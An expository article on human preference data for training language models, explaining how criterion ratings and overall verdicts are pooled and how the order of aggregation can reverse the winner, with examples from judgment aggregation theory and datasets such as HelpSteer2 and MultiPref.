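# Criterion-by-Criterion Judgments and Overall Verdicts in Human Preference Data

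## What annotators are asked when preference data is collected

Preference data records human judgments about the output of AI models. Companies and research groups collect it to train and compare language models, the systems behind chatbots. The people who give the judgments, called annotators, include crowdworkers, professionals in the field the text is about, and ordinary users. An annotator reads a prompt and one or more responses to it, then answers a question about them.

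Annotators are asked for two main kinds of judgment. An overall verdict is a single judgment of which response is better, all things considered. A criterion judgment is a rating or comparison on one named quality, such as accuracy, and someone other than the annotator later works out how to combine these judgments. A computer can learn from either kind of label, but the two may not match, even when the same people judge the same pair of responses.

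### From a judgment to a trained model

The standard way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer has one or two models write a pair of responses to a prompt, and an annotator labels the pair. After collecting thousands of labels, the developer uses them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) says the reward model should give high scores to responses that follow instructions helpfully and safely, and low scores to those that don't. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human reads most of these responses, so a quirk in the original labels can affect the scores of many responses without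 anyone correcting it.

In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers grade AI output, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) list direct preference optimization as the other standard use of pairwise preferences. This method trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. They also describe newer work that builds the reward from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points attached.

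Training a reward model means reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. The loss used for overall verdicts is usually different from the one used for ratings.

For pairs, the usual choice rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the function that turns any number into a probability. The loss for one labelled pair is then

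L = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the two scores are equal, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. From this, the model learns how far apart the two scores should be. If three out of four annotators pick the same response and all four votes go into training, the loss for that pair is smallest when the favoured response scores about 1.1 points higher, because a gap of that size corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of being chosen.

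A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns only the difference between two responses' scores, because adding the same prompt-dependent number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) conclude in *HelpSteer2* that Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

Some annotators also rate how strong their preference is. If the strength m is 1, 2 or 3, a developer can include it in the loss by subtracting m from the gap inside σ, so that a strong preference calls for a wider gap. Wang and colleagues introduce an alternative that multiplies the whole loss by m, which amounts to showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once.

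For ratings, the usual choice is squared error. If s_k is the annotators' rating of a response on criterion k, and r_k(x, y) is the model's prediction of it, then

L = Σ_k ( r_k(x, y) − s_k )²

The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, summed over the criteria (or averaged, which is equivalent for training). A prediction of 2.5 where the rating was 4 adds 2.25 to the loss; a prediction of 3.5 adds 0.25. If one annotator gave a 2 and another a 4, the best single prediction is 3, so the model learns the average rating that people would give. Each response is rated on its own rather than against another, and a 3 is meant to mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. The reward models trained on HelpSteer2 ratings return five numbers per response, one for each criterion, which give more information than a single score but don't determine which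 of two responses is better.

### One task in both forms

Suppose a user asks why the sky turns red at sunset. Response A explains the physics correctly, but in a long paragraph full of jargon. Response B is brief and easy to follow, but part of its explanation is wrong.

In the first form, the screen shows both responses and the question "Which is better?" The annotator picks A or B, and may also be able to choose a tie. In the second form, the annotator rates each response from 0 to 4 for accuracy, for clarity, and for how well its length suits the prompt. For example, A might get 4, 2 and 2, and B might get 2, 4 and 3.

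An annotator who answers the first question has already decided how much an error matters next to a muddle, though nobody sees the reasoning. With the three ratings, nobody has decided it yet. Somebody has to supply a combination rule, which turns several criterion judgments into one label. A common one is the weighted sum

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. With equal weights, B wins the sunset example by 3.0 to 2.7. Give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each, and A wins by 3.2 to 2.6. The ratings have not changed at all. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*: when each response is ahead on something, a list of criteria without a stated trade-off may not determine a winner.

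Equal weights are a common default. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), which is about AI judges rather than human ones, gives the same formula and notes that existing rubric-based judges typically weight every criterion equally. An older example is UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses on four attributes. According to Wang and colleagues, other researchers later turned it into preference pairs by averaging the four ratings and treating the response with the highest average as preferred.

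Real annotation tasks are messier than the sunset example, in ways that matter later. For one thing, a criterion can describe a response without praising it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, the forerunner of HelpSteer2, define four attributes besides overall helpfulness:

- correctness: the response includes all pertinent facts, without errors
- coherence: it is consistent and clearly expressed
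- complexity: its intellectual depth, from text that anyone could write to text that needs an expert
- verbosity: the amount of detail

A verbosity score of 4 means the response is long, but a long response may or may not be good. Whoever writes the rule for combining the scores must decide whether length counts for or against a response.

Guidelines can also constrain the overall verdict. In the preference extension of HelpSteer2, they rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting, and clarity, and annotators should resolve trade-offs in favor of the higher-ranked criterion. If everything else is tied, they should prefer the shorter response. This rule for combining criteria includes formatting, which is not one of the five attributes the same annotators have just rated.

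The line between rating and comparing is also blurry. For the original HelpSteer, annotators rated each response without reference to the others, partly to save work, since four responses need four ratings but make six pairs. For HelpSteer2, the team introduced some comparison by having annotators rate two responses to the same prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much better score. Researchers also convert ratings into comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, subtracts one HelpSteer2 helpfulness score from the other and treats a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. Wang and colleagues point out that this conversion can miss a preference, because two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable.

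### Two poolings and two orders

Producing one label per pair from several annotators and several criteria requires combining judgments across both. Different annotators' answers can be combined by majority vote, by averaging, or by discarding the outlier and averaging the rest. Judgments on different criteria can be combined by a stated rule or in the annotator's head.

The developer can pool annotators' judgments before or after the criteria are combined into a verdict. Under the premise-based procedure, the developer pools the annotators' judgments on each criterion and then applies the combination rule to the pooled results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each annotator reaches an overall verdict and the developer pools the verdicts. The names come from judgment aggregation theory, where the criteria correspond to premises and the verdict to the conclusion.

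If three annotators compare responses A and B to the sunset question, the premise-based route averages their accuracy, clarity, and length ratings separately for each response, then applies the weights once to those averages. In the conclusion-based route, each annotator picks a winner, and the response with the most votes wins. The two routes can produce different winners.

HelpSteer2 has data of both kinds. On the ratings side, three annotators scored each response, and the vendor brought in two more when their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The team kept the three annotations most in agreement and averaged them, attribute by attribute. Anyone who then combines the five averages into one score has followed the premise-based procedure. (The filtering was heavy: about half of all annotations did not make it into the final set of 10,681 prompts with two responses each.)

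The preference labels in the same dataset are conclusion-based. Three to five annotators each gave a verdict from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 (Response 2 is much better). The team took the three most similar verdicts, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. It dropped pairs whose three verdicts spanned more than 2 points, and for training it also dropped pairs that rounded to zero. Verdicts of −1, −1 and 1 average to about −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair gets no training label, although a majority vote would have favored Response 1. Even when the order of the two poolings is fixed, there are still many ways to do each one.

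### Datasets that hold both kinds of judgment

Most preference datasets hold overall verdicts or ratings, but not both. Four that have both are listed here.

| Dataset | Who judged | Criteria | Form of the criterion judgments | Form of the overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 with its preference extension | About 1,000 US annotators, usually three to five per pair | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | A rating of each response from 0 to 4 | Six grades of preference with no tie, plus "neither response is valid" |
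| MultiPref | 227 annotators; two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | A comparison of the two responses | A comparison on a five-point scale |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 people in the US and UK, each judging their own conversation | Task performance and reasoning; communication style; interaction fluidity; trust, ethics and safety | A better, tie, or B better | A better, tie, or B better |
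| JudgmentBench | 51 lawyers | Items of an expert-written rubric, different for each task | Points for each item, with deductions for faults | A choice between two responses with no tie |

HelpSteer2 includes "helpfulness" among its criteria, but annotators treat it as a rating of the whole response, so it is closer to an overall verdict given on one response at a time.

MultiPref is the best suited of the four to testing both orders, because several people judged the same pair, each gave both kinds of judgment, and the dataset keeps their individual answers. Among later papers, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe it most fully. They use the data in *ResponseRank*, a method for learning how strong a preference is. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Annotators counted as experts if they had a graduate degree in the relevant field. Besides comparing responses,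 annotators gave written justifications and said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset records how long they took. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the four annotators of each pair judged it independently.

Later users have combined those four people's judgments in different ways. The official overall label is a majority vote, which makes it a conclusion-based label. For training, Kaufmann and colleagues instead drew one of the four annotations at random, to imitate ordinary data collection. They also computed an agreement score that counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as a half, subtracts the votes for the other side and divides by four. Two clear votes and one slight vote for a response, against one slight vote for its rival, give a score of 0.5. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* keeps the fraction of annotators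 on each side. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, treats crowdworkers and experts as two separate pools. Each pool has two people, so a majority exists only when they agree, and the main comparison therefore includes only the response pairs on which each pool was unanimous.

*Whose Gold?* notes that HelpSteer2's attribute scores are already aggregated, with no record of which annotator gave which score. Researchers can combine the averaged criteria however they like, but they cannot combine each annotator's ratings before averaging.

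*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, which comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies. Participants chose their own topic and chatted with two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, with each message going to both models at once. They then answered five questions, one on each of four criteria and one on the overall winner. The team had chosen the criteria using factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to move together, on data from a pilot study. Participants judged only their own conversations, so each conversation has one person's judgments, and answers can be pooled across people only by model. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties turns the pooled answers into a score for each model on each question.

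In JudgmentBench, no lawyer gave both kinds of judgment on the same task. Each of the 51 lawyers worked through up to 30 legal tasks in random order, alternating between rubric scoring and pairwise comparison. On a rubric task, they scored three AI-written documents against the rubric; on a comparison task, they chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. They could skip tasks outside their expertise, but they could not opt out of either form of judgment. The legal experts who wrote the rubrics set the points in advance, so the rule for combining scores was fixed before any lawyer read a document.

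## How the order of aggregation can change the winner

Pooling annotators' judgments on each criterion and then deriving a verdict can give the opposite label from pooling their overall verdicts, even when each annotator's verdict follows from their own criterion judgments. Whether this can happen depends on the form of the judgments (yes or no, a comparison of two responses, or a number) and on how the developer pools them.

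### Passing every criterion and failing overall

Three annotators check a single response. They all accept the same rule: a response is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Under the premise-based procedure, the developer takes a majority vote on accuracy and another on safety. The response passes both, so it is acceptable under the rule. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the developer counts only the votes in the last column, and the response fails. The majority row is inconsistent with the rule, even though each annotator's row is consistent with it, because annotators 1 and 2 form the majority for accuracy, annotators 1 and 3 form the majority for safety, and only annotator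 1 belongs to both.

This is the doctrinal paradox. When two criteria must both hold, it occurs exactly if more than half the group accepts each criterion but fewer than half accept both (Christian List, 2002, *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*).

If the response must also be relevant, there are three criteria, and each of the three annotators can find that it fails a different one. Every criterion then passes 2–1, but all three annotators reject the response.

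A rule built on "or" has the same problem. Suppose a developer flags a response if it breaks at least one of three content policies, and each of three annotators sees a breach of a different policy. All three would flag the response, but each breach gets only one vote, so the premise-based procedure leaves it unflagged. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) gives a political version in which three legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons, even though a majority rejects each reason.

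These reversals run in one direction. If a majority of annotators find a response both accurate and safe, then a majority find it accurate and a majority find it safe. The premise-based procedure therefore accepts every response that the conclusion-based procedure accepts, and sometimes more. When flags are joined by "or", the premise-based procedure flags only responses that the conclusion-based procedure also flags, and sometimes fewer. In both cases, pooling the judgments on each criterion first can let more responses through, which matters if the check is meant to keep bad ones out.

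The paradox comes from the study of courts. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, imagined a criminal appeal on two grounds: that the trial admitted a coerced confession, and that jury selection was discriminatory. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Each ground fails 2–1, so a court that votes issue by issue upholds the conviction, although two of its three judges think the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager found this troubling because both of those judges, sitting alone, would have reversed the conviction. But they also saw an argument for voting by issue, because agreement on the reasons may help a court treat similar cases alike.

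In a 1993 California Law Review article, Kornhauser and Sager called the conflict a "doctrinal paradox" and argued that neither way of counting is always superior. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) illustrates it with a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge finds both, one finds only a breach, and one finds only a contract. Their yeses and noes follow the same pattern as those of the three annotators above.

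Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, points to earlier versions of the idea by Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952. The philosopher Philip Pettit later argued that any group that bases its decisions on reasons can face the problem, and renamed it the discursive dilemma. List treats the two names as equivalent, while Mongin (2012) insists on separating them.

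*The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (Cohen, 2010) describes a real example, the 1998 US Supreme Court case Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel. A company that had left the coal business in 1965 challenged a 1992 law that made it pay for the health benefits of its former miners. Four justices thought the law took property unconstitutionally but did not violate due process. One justice thought the reverse. The other four found neither violation. The law survived the property challenge 5–4 and the due process challenge 8–1, but the Court found it unconstitutional 5–4 because it uses a conclusion-based procedure, counting votes on the outcome.

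### Winning every criterion and losing the vote

In preference data, annotators usually compare two responses without using a pass mark. Suppose five annotators compare responses X and Y on accuracy, clarity and length, and each prefers the response that wins on more of these criteria.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Length | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Annotator 2 | X | Y | X | X |
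| Annotator 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Annotator 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Annotator 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

X wins the vote, although Y wins every criterion. Re-weighting the criteria after pooling cannot make X win, because Y Pareto-dominates X, meaning that it is at least as good on every pooled criterion and better on at least one. Any weighted sum of the pooled results with non-negative weights therefore picks Y.

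The example is an instance of Ostrogorski's paradox, named after the Russian political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski. In the political version, each voter backs the party they agree with on most issues, yet the winning party can hold the minority position on every issue. Grandi puts this paradox and the doctrinal paradox into one framework, in which each person gives a row of yes-or-no answers that satisfies some constraint, but the row of majority answers violates it. In the table above, the constraint is that the last entry in a row must match most of the entries before it.

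The table shows the only pattern, apart from relabeling the annotators or criteria, in which X wins the vote among five annotators while Y carries all three criteria. To win the vote, X needs at least three supporters who each give it at least two criteria, which makes at least six criterion wins. If Y carries every criterion, X can have at most two wins on each, which makes at most six. X must therefore have exactly six wins, with two from each of three supporters and two on each criterion.

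With three annotators and three criteria, Y cannot win every criterion while X wins the overall vote. To win the vote, X needs two annotators to prefer it on at least two criteria each, which makes four judgments in its favor, but it can have at most three if Y wins every criterion. Y can still win two of the three criteria and lose the vote. For example, annotator 1 might prefer X on accuracy and clarity and Y on length, annotator 2 might prefer X on accuracy and length and Y on clarity, and annotator 3 might prefer Y on all three. Y then wins clarity and length, but X wins the vote 2–1 because annotators 1 and 2 each prefer it on most criteria.

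The conflict arises because an overall vote does not record the margin. X's three supporters each prefer it by two criteria to one, and Y's two supporters each prefer it by three to none, but every annotator casts one vote. If the developer recorded margins instead, X would get +1 from each of its three supporters and −3 from each of the other two annotators, for a total of −3. Counting by criterion gives the same total, because X loses each of the three criteria by one vote.

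### Why averages agree

The two totals match because of a general fact about sums. Both orders always give the same answer if the scores are numerical, every annotator's scores get the same weights, and the developer pools by averaging.

To prove it, let d_ik be the number of points by which annotator i rates X above Y on criterion k. A negative number means that Y is ahead. There are n annotators and K criteria, and w_k is the weight on criterion k. Annotator i's overall verdict is

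V_i = Σ_k w_k d_ik

The conclusion-based procedure averages these verdicts:

(1/n) Σ_i V_i = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k w_k d_ik = Σ_k w_k [ (1/n) Σ_i d_ik ]

The last step adds the same terms criterion by criterion instead of person by person. It also moves w_k outside the sum over annotators, which is valid only because w_k is the same for everyone. The expression in square brackets is the average gap on criterion k, so the right-hand side is the result of the premise-based procedure, which averages each criterion and then applies the weights. The two procedures therefore give the same number and the same winner.

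This example reuses the two answers about red sunsets, with weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.2 each on clarity and length. The table shows A's rating minus B's. The first annotator gives the ratings used earlier. The second rates B one point higher on clarity, and the third rates B one point higher on length. Each of these two rates the answers equally on the other criteria.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Length | Weighted verdict |
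|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Average | +0.67 | −1 | −0.67 | +0.07 |

Averaging the last column gives +0.07, and so does applying the weights to the three averages in the bottom row. A wins narrowly with either method. But if the developer asks each annotator only which response is better and counts votes, B wins 2–1.

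The proof still works if some annotators, such as experts, count for more than others, as long as each person's weight is the same for every criterion. It fails if people skip criteria or if the developer discards outliers separately for each criterion, because the averages then come from different groups of people.

Developers who use one set of weights for everyone and want the average weighted score can calculate it from averaged ratings, such as those in HelpSteer2, without the individual ratings.

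### When annotators weigh the criteria differently

Real annotators probably do not all care equally about accuracy and clarity, so the weights behind their overall verdicts may differ.

Write w_ik for the weight that annotator i puts on criterion k. The average verdict is now (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k w_ik d_ik. The premise-based procedure needs a single set of weights, and the natural choice is the annotators' average weights, w̄_k, applied to the average gaps, d̄_k. Subtracting one result from the other gives

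gap = Σ_k [ (1/n) Σ_i w_ik d_ik − w̄_k d̄_k ] = Σ_k Cov(w_k, d_k)

The bracketed expression is a covariance across annotators (the version that divides by n). It is positive when people who put more weight on a criterion also tend to rate X higher on it than others do. The difference between the two procedures is the sum of these covariances over all the criteria.

Two annotators are enough to show how the order of aggregation can change the result. The first assigns weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two criteria and scores the gaps as +1 and −1, where a positive gap favors X. The second assigns weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and scores the gaps as −1 and +1. Both reach a verdict of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so both prefer X and the mean verdict is +0.6. But the scores on each criterion average to 0, so pooling the criteria first gives 0, whatever weights the developer uses. On each criterion, the weights differ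 from their mean by 0.3 and the scores differ from theirs by 1, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.3. The two covariances add up to 0.6, which is the difference between the two results.

Changing each −1 to −1.2 turns the tie into a reversal. Both annotators still prefer X, now by 0.56, but the average gap on each criterion is −0.1, so X is behind on every pooled criterion.

Different weights alone do not produce a gap. If everyone agrees about the scores, each covariance is zero, however much people disagree about what matters. It is also zero if the weights vary but are unrelated to the scores. The size of the gap is limited because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the standard deviation between people is 0.1 for the weights and one point for the scores, each criterion can add at most 0.1 to the gap, which could change the winner only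 when the pair is close.

Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, and Jane cares only about convenience. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, while Lisa and Jane think the ribs are better. The bistro is closer. If the friends vote directly on where to eat, the bistro wins 2–1, with votes from Patricia and Jane. But if they first vote on what should count, they choose food 2–1, and if they then vote on which food is better, they choose the ribs 2–1. Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should go to the bistro. Each friend has the final say on her own preferences and doesn't owe the others a reason for them.

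They contrast preferences with judgments, which are claims that others can dispute. Annotators supply both. An annotator who decides whether a response gets the physics right is making a judgment, but the view that accuracy should count four times as much as brevity looks more like a preference, at least until the guidelines specify the weights.

The table below lists the steps that can make the two orders give different results, with an example of each. Gaps are X's rating minus Y's, and the criteria have equal weight unless otherwise noted.

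| Step | Example | Criteria pooled first | Verdicts pooled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The three sunset annotators, with the weights used above | Average ratings favour A by 0.07 | B wins the vote 2–1 |
| Pass threshold | Accuracy ratings of 3, 3 and 0, with a pass mark of 3 | The average is 2, so the response fails | Two of three annotators pass it |
| Veto | A 0 for accuracy or safety rules a response out; the pairs of ratings are (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 4) | Both averages are 2.7, so there is no veto | Two of three annotators reject it |
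| Median | Gaps on two criteria of (+3, −1), (−1, +3) and (−1, −1) | Both medians are −1, so Y wins | Verdicts are +1, +1 and −1, with a median of +1, so X wins |
| Rounding | Average gaps of +0.4, +0.4 and −0.6, rounded to whole numbers | 0, 0 and −1, so Y wins | The mean unrounded verdict is +0.07, so X wins |
| Personal weights | The two annotators with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0, a tie | +0.6, so X wins |

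The threshold example needs only one criterion, because averaging the ratings and then applying the pass mark can give a different result from applying the pass mark to each rating and then counting the passes. The first five steps are all nonlinear, so a small change in someone's rating can have no effect or a large one. With personal weights, each verdict is still a weighted sum, but the proof no longer applies because it assumes everyone uses the same weights. A separate body of theorems addresses whether a better voting rule could avoid the conflict entirely.

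### How often the winner changes

Showing that a reversal can happen gives little indication of how often it does. List calculated the probability of the simplest doctrinal paradox, in which two criteria must both hold, and later published the work as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). In the basic model, each person independently gives one of four answers (yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes or no/no), and the chance of each answer is the same for everyone.

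For three people, the calculation fits on one line. The only pattern that produces the paradox is one person saying yes/yes, one saying yes/no and one saying no/yes. There are six ways to assign those answers to three people, so the probability is

6 × P(yes/yes) × P(yes/no) × P(no/yes)

If all four answers are equally likely, the result is 6/64, or about 9 per cent. For five people, the same method gives about 15 per cent. For larger groups, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, as a selection of List's figures shows.

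| Chances of yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes, no/no | 3 people | 11 people | 51 people | Limit for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 11% | 32% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 | 13% | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 22% | 62% | 98% | 100% |

In a large group in the first row, only about a quarter of people say yes to both criteria, so the overall verdict is almost certainly no. Each criterion has an even chance of getting a majority, and the chance that both do is a quarter, which gives the limit of 25 per cent. In the other rows, the group's proportions stabilize as it grows, so the paradox becomes either nearly certain or nearly impossible.

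Annotation usually involves three to five people, so the relevant figures are on the left-hand side of the table. With three annotators and two criteria, the formula gives at most 22 per cent, which it reaches when yes/yes, yes/no and no/yes are equally likely and nobody answers no/no. If nine annotators in ten find nothing wrong and the rest split evenly between the two faults, it gives only 1.4 per cent.

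Adding criteria widens the range of annotator accuracy over which the paradox arises in large groups. Suppose a response meets every criterion, and each annotator judges each one correctly with the same probability, independently of the others. List shows that with two criteria and a probability between 50 and 71 per cent, the paradox becomes certain as the group grows, because a majority gets each criterion right but most individuals make a mistake on at least one. Above 71 per cent, the paradox vanishes in large groups. This threshold rises to 79 per cent for three criteria and 84 per cent for four. The same formula, the k-th root of one half for k criteria, gives 93 per cent for ten.

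Small panels feel the effect as well. On these assumptions, three annotators who are each right 90 per cent of the time produce a reversal on 4 per cent of flawless responses when there are two criteria. With a ten-item rubric on which every item must pass, the figure is 47 per cent. Each item usually survives a majority vote, while most annotators find some item to fail. (Which procedure is then more likely to be right overall is a separate matter, since real responses often do have faults.)

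The 47 per cent figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. Annotators who like a response may pass it on every criterion (the halo effect), and those who dislike it may fail it on every criterion. List notes that strong dependence between one person's judgments makes the paradox much rarer. If each person is either right about both criteria or wrong about both, the paradox cannot occur. So the figure is probably much too high for annotators who form one general impression and score every item to match.

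List also tried a less arbitrary assumption than equal chances for all four answers, treating every possible set of chances as equally likely. With two criteria, the average frequency of the conflict then tends to 12.5 per cent as the group grows. When the four answers are equally likely, the limit is 25 per cent, well above the corresponding 8.8 per cent for the best-known voting paradox, Condorcet's, in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. List cautions that these results do not prove that the conflict is common in practice.

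There is little evidence from actual votes. List cites a study of three environmental propositions on California's ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. Nobody held a separate vote on the whole package, so the result suggests that the conditions for a reversal were present but does not show that one occurred.

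Cohen reports that scholars had found roughly twenty voting paradoxes in the US Supreme Court's history, and adds eleven that they had overlooked or misclassified, in cases that seemed to raise only one issue. Some justices in those cases were also deciding whether to overrule an earlier decision, and once that second question is counted, the majority views on the issues imply a different outcome from the one the Court reached. The total of about thirty is a tiny share of the Court's decisions. But judges hear the same arguments, discuss the case and often share a legal outlook, so their rate of paradoxes is a poor guide to the rate among annotators working alone.

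There does not seem to be any published count of how often the order of aggregation changes the winner in human preference data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that aggregation becomes harder when annotators provide more complex input, for reasons familiar from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual choices, but it gives no frequency. The nearest figure comes from AI judges. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset in which a fixed rule turns an AI judge's labels on criteria such as correctness and completeness into preference pairs. When three other AI judges relabelled all 2,400 responses and their labels went through the same rule, 91.7 per cent of the 1,220 pairs kept their direction and 1.2 per cent reversed. That test changed the judges but kept the order of aggregation fixed, so it measures how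 much the labels depend on who judges, not how often pooling the verdicts first would have picked the other response.

Researchers could use MultiPref's individual answers to count how often the order of aggregation changes the winner in real data. The count would depend on the rule for combining criteria, and with four annotators per pair there would be many ties. One way to avoid choosing weights is to count the pairs in which a response wins the pooled vote on all three criteria but loses the overall vote. Some of these reversals might still come from annotators whose overall verdicts do not follow from their own criterion judgments.

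## What the judgment aggregation theorems rule out

Most of the reversals so far came from majority voting. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a large family of other voting rules has the same problem, and later theorems extended the result to more rules. These results assume that an annotator's answers on the criteria logically constrain their overall verdict. In most preference datasets, the answers constrain the verdict only loosely or not at all, so the theorems matter more for checklists than for ordinary comparisons of two responses.

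### The List–Pettit theorem

The theorem concerns two or more people who judge a set of propositions (the agenda). The agenda must include two basic propositions, p and q, along with "p and q" and "not (p and q)". For the annotators who checked a single response in the previous section, p is "the response is accurate", q is "the response is safe", and "p and q" amounts to "the response is acceptable". According to List and Puppe's survey *Judgment aggregation* (2007), "p or q" or "if p then q" would also work in place of "p and q".

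List and Pettit assume that the set of propositions each person accepts is:

- complete: for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either the proposition or its negation
- consistent: it never contains both
- deductively closed: it contains everything on the agenda that follows from its other members

They want the group's set to have the same three properties. They also place three conditions on the rule that turns the personal sets into the group's set:

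- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of personal sets with these properties.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap sets with each other.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which people accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule can do all of this. To prove it for three people, suppose annotator 1 accepts both p and q, annotator 2 accepts only p, and annotator 3 accepts only q. Annotators 2 and 3 then also accept "not (p and q)", so each of the three propositions has exactly two supporters. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every proposition. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them.

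If it accepts all three, it accepts p and q, so deductive closure makes it accept "p and q", which contradicts "not (p and q)". If it accepts none of the three, completeness makes it accept "p and q", since it does not accept the negation. Deductive closure then makes it accept p, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of them.

The proof extends to any larger odd number by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. With an even number, such as MultiPref's four annotators, a tie is enough for the proof. If half the group accepts "p and q" and half rejects it, the group must accept both the proposition and its negation, or neither.

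The argument does not depend on majority voting. Suppose the group instead accepts any proposition that an odd number of people support. In the three-person example, it then rejects p, which has two supporters, but accepts "p and q", which has one.

### The conditions as choices in a pipeline

Each condition corresponds to something a developer might do when turning annotators' answers into labels. Systematicity has two parts, so it takes up two rows.

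| Condition | A pipeline that meets it | A pipeline that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Uses every self-consistent set of answers | Drops annotators or responses when people disagree too much |
| Anonymity | Counts every annotator equally | Gives experts more weight, or lets a senior reviewer decide |
| Systematicity: independence | Works out each label from the answers to that question alone | Computes the verdict from the pooled criteria |
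| Systematicity: neutrality | Uses the same threshold for every question | Takes a majority on accuracy but lets one objection settle safety |
| Completeness | Gives every question a label | Leaves close calls unlabeled |
| Consistency and deductive closure | Publishes labels that obey the rule linking criteria to verdict | Publishes pooled criteria and pooled verdicts side by side, even if they clash |

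Few real pipelines meet all of these conditions, and it isn't obvious that they should. HelpSteer2's filtering, for example, gives up universal domain.

Neutrality is the hardest condition to defend. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, argues that systematicity has only technical advantages, because it applies regardless of what the propositions mean. A developer could reasonably want a stricter test for safety than for clarity. Giving up anonymity instead doesn't help much. Mongin describes a stronger version of the theorem, by Pauly and van Hees, in which the rule only has to avoid dictatorship, where the group always copies the same person. So under systematicity, giving experts extra votes doesn't help unless one expert gets all the power.

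### Pooling each question separately

A developer who gives up neutrality but keeps independence can set a different threshold for each question, though each label still depends only on the answers to its own question. One advantage is that adding or removing a question cannot change the other labels as long as the annotators' answers stay the same.

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, studied agendas on which the criteria always settle the verdict. Besides independence, they required that extra support for a proposition never count against it, and that every consistent set of answers be a possible result. Only oligarchies meet these conditions. In an oligarchy, each question has a default answer, and the group departs from it only if every member of some fixed subgroup does. This is a dictatorship if the subgroup has one member and a unanimity rule if it includes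 everybody.

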